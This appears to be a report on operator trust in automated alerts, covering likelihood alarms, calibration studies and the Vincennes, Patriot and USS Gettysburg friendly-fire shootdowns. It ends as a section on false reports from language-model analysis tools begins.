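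Koltai and colleagues studied trust among 15 experimental test pilots through questionnaires, interviews and observation. Eleven of them marked on a graph their initial and current trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Their trust tended to start too low and end close to calibrated, though still slightly sceptical. Most were comfortable with automation that did the whole job and then told them what it had done. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS were the least comfortable with high levels of automation.

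Pilots said that the lack of nuisance activations increased their trust in Auto-GCAS, and that their respect for its engineers had done so even before they flew with it. However, they were recalling their earlier trust, and all of them had helped develop or test the system, which may have made them more favourable. The study didn't compare Auto-GCAS with a version that activated more often, so it can't show how much of the trust came from avoiding nuisance activations. It also took place before ordinary squadrons had the system.

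Some pilots' comments suggested that they could come to trust Auto-GCAS too much. Three of the 15 pilots thought it would change how people flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying low. Pilots also disagreed about a display of two chevrons that move toward each other and meet when the automatic recovery begins. Some liked it because they could see the recovery coming and pull up first, while others worried that pilots would use it to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Overconfidence in their own flying could also be a problem, since several pilots described the system as useful for their colleagues without mentioning any benefit to themselves.

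#### Aircraft and pilots saved

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how Auto-GCAS took over an F-16 and rolled it upright in May 2016, after a foreign pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness during a manoeuvre. In May 2020, Defence Blog reported that the system had saved 9 F-16s and 10 pilots. The latest available total from AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that the system reportedly saved in June 2020. AFRL's total seems to leave this case out, since the July save would account for the whole increase since May.

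The number is probably higher by now. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, but gives no new total. To judge how well the 1.5-second limit works in service, evaluators would also need to know how often the system has activated needlessly, but none of these reports gives that figure.

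## Showing operators how certain an alert is

Alerts that pass a combat system's filters usually look alike, whether the evidence behind them is overwhelming or barely crosses the threshold. A likelihood alarm has more than two levels, so it shows the operator roughly how probable the threat is.

### Splitting one threshold into several

An ordinary alarm compares the evidence with one threshold, and a likelihood alarm adds a second, higher one. Evidence above both thresholds produces a red alarm, evidence between them produces a yellow warning, and anything lower produces a green light. Adding the second threshold does not make the detector more sensitive or change which cases it flags.

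Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used such an alarm in a simulated chemical plant. The detector inspected 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty:

| Signal | Containers | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary alarm** | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| **Likelihood alarm: red** | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| **Likelihood alarm: yellow** | 52 | 15 | 29% |
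| **Green light (both systems)** | 32 | 1 | 3% |

Most of the ordinary alarms are false. The second threshold separates 16 alerts that are nearly all true from 52 yellow alerts that are mostly false. However, about half of the faulty containers the detector caught are in the yellow group, so an operator who ignores yellow warnings will miss them.

The split between red and yellow warnings is much less favourable when threats are rare. In the earlier example, the combat system flags 9 or 10 of the 10 hostile contacts, along with about 500 harmless ones. Under the normal model, if half of the red warnings were true, they would cover only 5 of the hostile contacts. The other 4 or 5 that the system flags would be among roughly 500 yellow warnings, of which fewer than 1 in 100 would be true. For 88% of red warnings to be true, as in the chemical plant, they could cover only 2 or 3 of the 10 hostile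 contacts.

### Checking a displayed probability

A system can display a probability instead of a colour. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often threats turn up. For example, of the contacts that a calibrated system rates as 80% likely to be hostile, about 80% are hostile.

To check whether the displayed probabilities are calibrated, an evaluator needs cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the system. The evaluator groups them into bands by displayed probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), then compares the average probability in each band with the share of cases that were real threats. A reliability diagram plots these two values for each band, and a calibrated system's points lie along the diagonal. If only 120 of 200 contacts rated at about 80% were hostile, or 60%, the system is overconfident in that band.

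Engineers can often correct this without changing the detector. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses two common methods to convert raw scores into probabilities: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never goes down.

A calibrated system can still be useless. If one contact in a thousand on a patrol is hostile, a system that gives every contact a 0.1% probability of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help operators tell which contacts are hostile.

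Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a system is calibrated in a trial where half the contacts are hostile, and it rates one of them at 90%. The evidence has multiplied the odds that the contact is hostile by 9. On a patrol where about 1 in 1,000 contacts is hostile, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about 0.9%. Unless someone adjusts the system for the new base rate, it will display 90% for contacts that are almost certainly harmless.

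The check also takes a long time when threats are rare. If a band contains only 20 contacts and 18 of them are hostile, the true hostile share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

### When extra levels help

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested them with more than three levels, although most later experiments used three. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude from this research that likelihood alarms can lead people to respond to more true alerts and fewer false ones. The benefit seems greatest when people are busy and the system is prone to false alarms.

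The chemical-plant task came from an experiment published by Wiczorek and Manzey in 2014. Participants ordered chemicals, which involved subtracting three-digit numbers, while deciding whether to repair each container without being able to inspect it. With the ordinary alarm, they acted on about 70% of alerts. With the three-level alarm, they acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings, or 47% of all alerts, and they did better at ordering.

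Wiczorek and Manzey argue that a yellow warning only indicates a possible fault, so people may not count it as an error if there isn't one, which could protect the system's credibility. Even so, participants with the likelihood alarm ignored more alerts in total than those with the ordinary one. The cry-wolf effect persisted, but mainly for yellow warnings, where ignoring an alert was more often the right decision.

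The follow-up by Wiczorek and colleagues compared alerts with two, three and four levels in a test of 44 students. The fourth level split the yellow warnings into 18 amber ones, half of which were true, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of which were true. Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback, and were then told how often each colour was right. They had five seconds to decide about each container.

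| System | Alerts acted on, of 68 | Faulty containers repaired, of 29 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two levels** | 38 | about 16 | about 22 |
| **Three levels** | 28 (16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow) | about 18 | about 10 |
| **Four levels** | 29 (16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow) | about 20 | about 9 |

The last two columns are estimates from the response counts, assuming that participants could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. In the experiment, participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. Misses did not fall significantly, and this time the extra levels did not help with the ordering task.

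The fourth level seems to have helped by making a good strategy easier to find, and probably not by giving people more information. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated yellow like green, which in effect gave them an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. The scoring supports this explanation. Participants lost two points for each needless repair or missed fault, so the best strategy with three levels was to act on every red alarm and ignore every yellow warning. This would have produced about 17 wrong decisions on the 68 alerts. The best possible result with four levels was also about 17, because an amber warning was no more likely to be right than wrong.

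That strategy was good only because misses and false alarms were equally bad. If a miss were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, it would be worth acting even on the yellow warnings that were true only 18% of the time. The participants ignored nearly all of them. A navy using this kind of display for missile warnings would have to make sure its crews did not learn to ignore yellow warnings too.

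Adding alert levels doesn't always help. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a third level to pilots' traffic alerts. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe's dissertation found that a higher false alarm rate worsened people's tracking and working memory, and that likelihood alerts did not offset these effects.

One possible reason is that people using a traffic display can judge a conflict for themselves, whereas the students in the chemical plant could judge only by the colour. But Bustamante's 2005 experiment, *A signal detection analysis of the effects of workload*, is evidence against this as a general rule. Likelihood information helped its participants distinguish true alarms from false ones whether or not they had other information about the task. That other information helped only participants with an ordinary alarm.

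### Confidence that changes during an event

A pilot who knows that a decision aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether to believe it now. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether showing pilots the aid's continually updated confidence would help. The aid was a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice building up on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence.

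The pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is important because an operator who has acted on a wrong diagnosis may otherwise keep making the situation worse.

These participants were experienced pilots doing a realistic task, so the experiment is better evidence about cockpits than the ones with students and containers. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from updating the displayed confidence, because no group saw the aid's confidence only once, when it first gave its advice.

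### Letting operators check the data

Letting operators look at the evidence is another way to reduce uncertainty. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that tested this with 256 participants, using a version of the same chemical plant. For all five groups, the detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised an alarm on 40% of the good ones. Only the number of faulty containers differed, so that alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

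In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or more of the alarms were true, most people responded to nearly all of them. In the three groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three responded to nearly all of them.

Ignoring the alarms made sense because the penalties for the two kinds of error were equal, so someone whose alarms were mostly false could get the most decisions right by never responding. Ignoring them also left more time for ordering chemicals, and the groups with less reliable alarms completed more orders.

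In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check a heat image of each container, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time, just two ignored more than half of them in the second block of trials, nobody ignored 90%, and most checked the image instead.

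Oddly, this led people to make better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. When 10% of the alarms were true, participants responded correctly to 98% of them because they looked at almost every container. When 70% were true, they responded correctly to only 82% because they more often made a repair without looking.

Checking the alarms took a lot of time. In the group with the least reliable alarms, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm, and only 4 of those alarms were true. Checking all 42 would take more than five and a half minutes. Participants in the three groups with the less reliable alarms averaged about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

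People also seemed more worried about misses than about false alarms, although the penalty for each was the same. Many participants accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair when 90% of alarms were true, but they would not accept a 10% risk of missing a fault when 10% of alarms were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem worse, or that people would rather be wrong by following an alarm than by ignoring it.

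Participants reacted similarly to green lights, checking almost none when 98% were correct but about 40% when 93% were correct. A small increase in misses can therefore take up a lot of the operator's time, even when the system gives no alert.

In the third experiment, the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds. The 60 participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern hardly changed, and only three ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

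Extra work had a larger effect on how people responded to alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant. When only 10% of the alarms were true, people ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% or 50% were true, checking was still the most common response. When 70% were true, people mostly followed the alarms without checking.

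Access to the data can prevent much of the cry-wolf effect, but it helped less when the alarms were least reliable and people were busiest. A frigate's crew under attack could face both conditions, with alarms even less reliable than the worst in these experiments. The crew also can't count on a check that always gives the right answer, because a second look at a radar track may leave them as unsure as before.

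People may also check alarms less as they gain experience. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students kept a drifting circle centred on the screen while searching a simulated drone's photographs for people. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and participants could switch displays to look at the photographs themselves. The aid's danger alarms were true 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that participants followed without looking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last.

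Participants varied widely around that average. By the end, about 15 followed nearly every alarm without checking it, and about as many almost never did so. Trusting the aid more was reasonable in this task, because tracking improved while search scores stayed about the same. It would be less reasonable where a single unchecked alarm could lead someone to fire at an airliner.

### When the displayed confidence misleads

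Showing a confidence score could make decisions worse if the score is wrong or people apply the wrong standard to it. Chowdhury and Tanvir examined this for security operations centres, where analysts decide whether to close alerts about a computer network or escalate them for investigation. Their results come entirely from simulation, and they describe a study with 40 participants but leave it for future work.

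The simulation used a public collection of network traffic and two detection models: logistic regression, which is a fairly simple statistical model, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A fixed rule took the place of the analyst in each of three conditions:

| Simulated display | Rule for escalating | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false escalations | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false escalations |
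|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No confidence shown** | At least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| **Misaligned confidence** | At least 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| **Aligned confidence** | At least 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The 9.1% threshold comes from the earlier rule for weighing errors. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false escalation, an alert is worth escalating when the chance of an attack is at least 1 in 11.

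With logistic regression, misaligned confidence led to 37% more missed attacks. With the random forest, it led to only 109 more missed attacks (0.4%) and over 4,000 fewer false escalations. By the paper's measure of cost, the random forest did slightly better with misaligned confidence than with no confidence display at all. This doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that misaligned confidence does harm.

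The increase in misses also follows largely from an assumption. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see raw confidence scores will escalate only at 70% or above, and a stricter threshold can never catch more attacks when the scores stay the same. The planned study would have to test whether real analysts behave that way.

The large improvement with aligned confidence has a similar explanation. The threshold fell from 50% to 9.1% at the same time as the researchers calibrated the probabilities, so the simulation can't separate the two effects. An additional safety rule escalated uncertain cases rated between 45% and 55%, but it could not have changed anything because all of those cases were already above the 9.1% threshold.

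The simulated analysts also followed every recommendation, however many were false. The aligned display raised false escalations by 57% for logistic regression and by about 50% for the random forest, compared with the display that showed no confidence. Real analysts might start to ignore some recommendations, and missed attacks would then rise again. The simulation illustrates how much the threshold matters when misses do serious harm, but it provides no evidence of how people respond to confidence displays.

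### Do operators have time for probabilities?

One objection to showing how certain an alert is is that someone under attack has no time to read a probability. Stress narrows attention, and a number such as 73% is one more thing to interpret. An operator might also wait for the number to rise before acting.

A graded signal can save more time than it takes to read, because it shows operators which alerts to check first. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) provides some evidence for this. Participants responded to alarms while doing several other tasks. With a likelihood alarm, they responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the true ones. The difference was particularly noticeable when workload was high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if graded signals took too long to read. In Bustamante's other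 experiment, the benefit was also greatest under high workload.

If each check took eight seconds, checking all 68 chemical-plant alerts would take about nine minutes. An operator who acted on the 16 red alarms at once and checked the other 52 alerts would need about seven minutes, but would make 2 needless repairs. With four levels, an operator who checked only the 18 amber warnings and ignored the yellow ones would need less than two and a half minutes, but would miss 6 of the 29 faulty containers that the detector had flagged. Most of the time saved therefore comes from ignoring the yellow warnings, which also causes the additional misses.

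Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. An analyst with a long queue and no immediate deadline can read a number and return to the weaker alerts later. On a warship, a few colours would probably work better than percentages, along with a way for another operator or sensor to check the yellow contacts. None of these experiments put people in physical danger, so the benefit under high workload may not carry over fully to combat.

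A helicopter crew with seconds to react to a missile cannot check the evidence or make much use of a probability. When people cannot check and a miss is far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm, however often the alarms are false. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for climb and descend commands from their collision-avoidance system.

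## Display design and identification errors in air defence

An air-defence crew usually sees a label on each contact, such as "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile", with little indication of how strong the evidence is. A wrong "hostile" label is a false alarm that other people can repeat and base further judgements on. In several cases, a crew has then shot down an airliner or one of their own side's aircraft.

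### How a contact becomes hostile

When a ship's radar detects something, the combat system opens a numbered track for it. The ship then sends a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, only military aircraft use Mode II, and Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners don't carry the encrypted modes and military equipment breaks down.

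A data link shares tracks between ships and aircraft, and software has to work out when two of them have detected the same thing. Operators interpret all this and report it over voice circuits to the officers who advise the commander, who decides whether to fire. A wrong label can enter at any of these steps:

| Step | How a wrong label can enter | Why it can persist |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar track** | A friendly aircraft's path fits the software's description of a missile | The symbol looks the same however poor the fit |
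| **Identification signal** | The equipment fails, or the reply comes from another aircraft | Nobody knows about the fault or repeats the check |
| **Shared data link** | The link drops out, or a track's number changes | People keep using the old information |
| **Crew reports** | An operator misreads or misremembers a value | Colleagues repeat the report, so it sounds confirmed |
| **Commander's decision** | The commander relies on a wrong report | There is no time to go back to the data |

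*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) estimates that a crew with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge a contact, and that two or three are rarely enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many aircraft fly in between. For those, whether the aircraft is climbing or descending is an important clue.

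### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the aircraft with some 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports, and the two differed on the aircraft's identity and altitude.

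The tapes show that the airliner sent a Mode III code throughout the flight. Early on, though, an operator's equipment briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area around the airfield, and he had to move this setting by hand to follow the aircraft. The Mode II code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The code never appeared again, but the crew had already entered the contact as an F-14. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the label.

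The tapes also show the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, the operator responsible for passing on track information reported that the aircraft was descending. His console would have shown it climbing, as would that of the captain's main air-defence adviser, who passed the report on without checking. The captain had his display set to the gunboats and relied on what he heard.

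The investigators could not fully explain the altitude error. Their medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening distort data that do not fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over track numbers. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, but the combat system had switched the airliner to the number used by another ship, USS Sides, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. The reply that 4474 was descending was correct, but it described the Navy jet. Both explanations could be correct, because the crew would have accepted a wrong answer more easily if it fit what they already believed.

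Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard it from a colleague, their agreement added no evidence. The captain of the Sides had independent evidence from his own radar, which showed a gradual climb. He judged the contact to be an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself.

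The airliner also came under suspicion because it did not answer repeated radio warnings. Its silence was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the standard warnings from US ships did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The crews' experience probably misled them too, since in the previous month US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners.

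Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other signs of a threat and the lack of time. Crowe still asked the Navy to look into marking contacts as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens that the captain and his advisers shared, which could not show live altitude.

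### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The Navy then started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly trace it to the incidents involving the Vincennes and USS Stark. In 1987 the Stark's captain did not fire at an approaching aircraft because he did not think it was a threat, and the aircraft attacked, killing members of his crew. A display that only made officers slower to fire might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Stark.

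The researchers wanted the display to suit the way officers already made decisions. An earlier analysis of 14 real incidents identified 103 judgements about what was happening. Officers reached about 87% of these by recognising a familiar pattern and the rest by building a story to explain the evidence.

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe early laboratory sessions in which ten teams worked through ambiguous encounters in a simulated cruiser's command centre. Observers recorded 148 errors. The most common were losing track of the overall tactical picture (33), failing to act on messages within the team (21) and being slow to notice or respond to an important contact (15). In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile aircraft's, when passing information and giving orders.

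A later experiment measured performance with simulated versions of the Navy's existing displays. Six pairs of officers, playing the captain and the tactical action officer, each went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest per scenario. Other Navy personnel played the supporting crew, because differences between real support teams had affected the earlier results. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure.

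Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the prototype that came out of this work. It had six modules:

| Module | What it showed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Track summary** | Clearly labelled current data on one contact, with the system's assessment of whether it was a threat | Misreading a value or losing time looking for it |
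| **Track history** | A graph of the contact's course, speed, altitude and range, with both sides' weapon ranges | Misremembering an earlier value and so missing a change |
| **Response manager** | The earliest and latest point at which each planned action would be useful | Forgetting a warning or defensive measure |
| **Basis for assessment** | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions each conclusion required | Noticing only the evidence that fits a first impression, and firing on friendly aircraft |
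| **Comparison to normal values** | Whether each feature fitted a typical threat or non-threat, or was unknown | Matching the contact to the wrong pattern |
| **Track priority list and alerts** | The most urgent contacts, the next action for each and past alerts | Overlooking an important contact |

The track history deals most directly with what went wrong on the Vincennes. On the existing displays, an officer who wanted to know whether an aircraft was descending had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with the current number. This is hard under stress, especially while following several other contacts. The track history shows the change on a graph, so the officer can see it at a glance.

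Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins evaluated the prototype with experienced officers. According to Hutchins and colleagues, it significantly improved the officers' decision-making. The officers found the data easier to read than on existing systems. They could also identify a contact's radar by moving the cursor over an entry, without asking the electronic warfare operator. However, a significant improvement can still be small, and the overall result doesn't show which of the six modules was responsible.

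The programme's scenarios also limit what its results can show about wrong identifications. Hutchins and Kowalski explain that the scenarios had no right or wrong outcome, and the suspicious aircraft eventually flew away. The researchers therefore assessed how the teams worked, for instance whether they issued warnings and used all their sources of information. Because the response manager prompted officers to take many of these steps, higher scores would be good evidence that officers forgot fewer steps, but weaker evidence that they could tell an airliner from a fighter.

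The prototype might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but would not have corrected every error. The brief F-14 code would presumably have appeared in the basis for assessment as evidence of a threat. If an officer had selected track 4474, the track history would have accurately graphed the descent of the wrong aircraft.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main job of the US Army's Patriot batteries was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But the batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18,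 killing three people, after classifying one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory describes the friendly-fire rate of 18%, or two of eleven engagements, as unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, however, so the batteries shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. As with the rare threats discussed earlier, a tiny error rate can still produce a large share of wrong decisions. There were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so if IFF failed on 1% of flights, 40 friendly aircraft would not respond to IFF for each missile.

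The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why a Patriot battery classified the British aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot software recognised such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. It did not answer the battery's encrypted IFF signal, probably because its transponder had lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

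The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

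The crew were following their training and the rules of engagement, although psychologists would call this automation bias. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited this war poorly. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

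Having more people look at the contact did not prevent the second shootdown. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming missile. If they were relying on similar radars and the same software, their agreement added little evidence that the contact was a missile.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better data sharing between air-defence systems, and a proper repair of the encrypted IFF. The IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

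### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded to American strikes on Yemen with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. That night the Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier for missiles and fired at them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, reports that the first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

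The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. At times it showed out-of-date replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or failed to match replies with tracks. The people on duty did not know about the fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the command centre while the jets were returning, and that the jets appeared on its displays as unknown contacts. Other data should have indicated that they were friendly.

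Several other sources of information were also unreliable that night. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, was down for about three hours that evening. It was back more than two hours before the shootdown, but it had failed repeatedly in the preceding days. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's airborne early-warning aircraft was having problems. Some of the cruiser's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made any remaining contact look suspicious.

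People then failed to stop the engagement. According to TWZ, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The carrier group's staff first saw signs of trouble while the cruiser was firing, when the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an anti-ship missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

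The cruiser Gettysburg had little chance to practise with the carrier group before the incident. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes. One member of the group's staff told investigators that their joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to try another way when something didn't work.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. This summary leaves out the faulty equipment, which the investigation covered. The investigators also held the captain responsible and judged his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known.

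Navy officials said the IFF problem affected other surface ships too. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use, and started 15 training initiatives. The best measure of whether the repairs worked would be how often friendly aircraft now appear as unknown.

Friendly-fire incidents continued in 2026, when the United States lost three F-15s over Kuwait early in the war with Iran. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that an F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December. US Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation is under way.

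### Showing when equipment has failed

The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, and the Gettysburg's operators did not know that their ship's IFF had a fault. A system health display would show operators which sensors and links are working, and since when.

A fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system can greatly weaken the evidence that a missing reply provides. Suppose the odds that an approaching contact is hostile are 1 to 20, and that hostile contacts never reply to IFF. If 99% of friendly aircraft reply, a missing reply multiplies those odds by 100, to 5 to 1. If a fault means that only half of friendly aircraft appear to reply, a missing reply only doubles the odds, to 1 to 10. Without a warning about the fault, the operator sees the same missing reply in both cases.

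A small fault light in a corner of the command centre would be easy to miss. It would be better to mark the affected tracks, so that "no reply" looks different from "IFF unreliable", and to show how old each reply is. The warning should stay on the display when a new shift takes over. If a label depends on a source that has since failed, the system could prompt the operator to confirm the label again.

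A system can only report faults that it detects. Some power failures in the Tornado's IFF apparently triggered no cockpit warning, so the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the aircraft to give one for every kind of failure. He also recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a controller after take-off. This exchange tests the whole chain, so it can reveal faults that nobody has thought of. A ship's crew could similarly check their IFF regularly against a friendly aircraft whose position they already know.

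Equipment health warnings can also become nuisance alarms. If an IFF system fails briefly several times a day and the crew can't repair it, they may soon ignore the warning. A record of how often known friendly aircraft have failed to reply in the past hour might be more useful than a light that keeps going on and off.

### Design, training and command

Each of these shootdowns had several causes, and different people would have had to correct them:

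| | Design | Training | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes** | Show altitude trends on the shared screens, and make changes of track number obvious | Check the console before passing on a critical report | Change the order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" |
| **Patriot** | Use narrower missile criteria, and warn aircrew of every IFF failure | Practise recognising false alarms and friendly aircraft | Provide safe return routes and working communications |
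| **Gettysburg** | Repair the IFF, and show operators when it is unreliable | Practise with the carrier's aircraft, and speak up about doubtful targets | Include the cruiser in planning, pass on known faults and order a ceasefire promptly |

The categories overlap. The Patriot criteria were part of the software, for example, but someone had to decide whether to tailor them to Iraq. Design changes work on every shift, however tired or new the crew. They would probably have helped most in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute and almost nothing to check the label against. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, some of the correct information was already available. A better display would have made it easier to notice, but the crews might still not have used it.

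Design could have done little about the slow ceasefire. Someone with authority still has to decide to press the button that stops an engagement, and people make that decision faster if they have practised it together.

Giving operators more control also takes time. The Patriot crew would probably have spared the Tornado by waiting, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. Extra time helps only if better information arrives. The captain of the Vincennes had clearance to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off until it was within about 10. During that time he received the false reports that it was descending.

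## False reports from AI analysis tools

Armed forces use language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to search and summarise documents and to draft reports. A false alarm from one of these programs is a fluent, well-organised account of a threat that isn't there. An air-defence officer who doubts a "hostile" label can look at the track behind it, but an intelligence analyst who doubts a language model's account may have nothing so direct to look at.

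### Why a false report is hard to recognise

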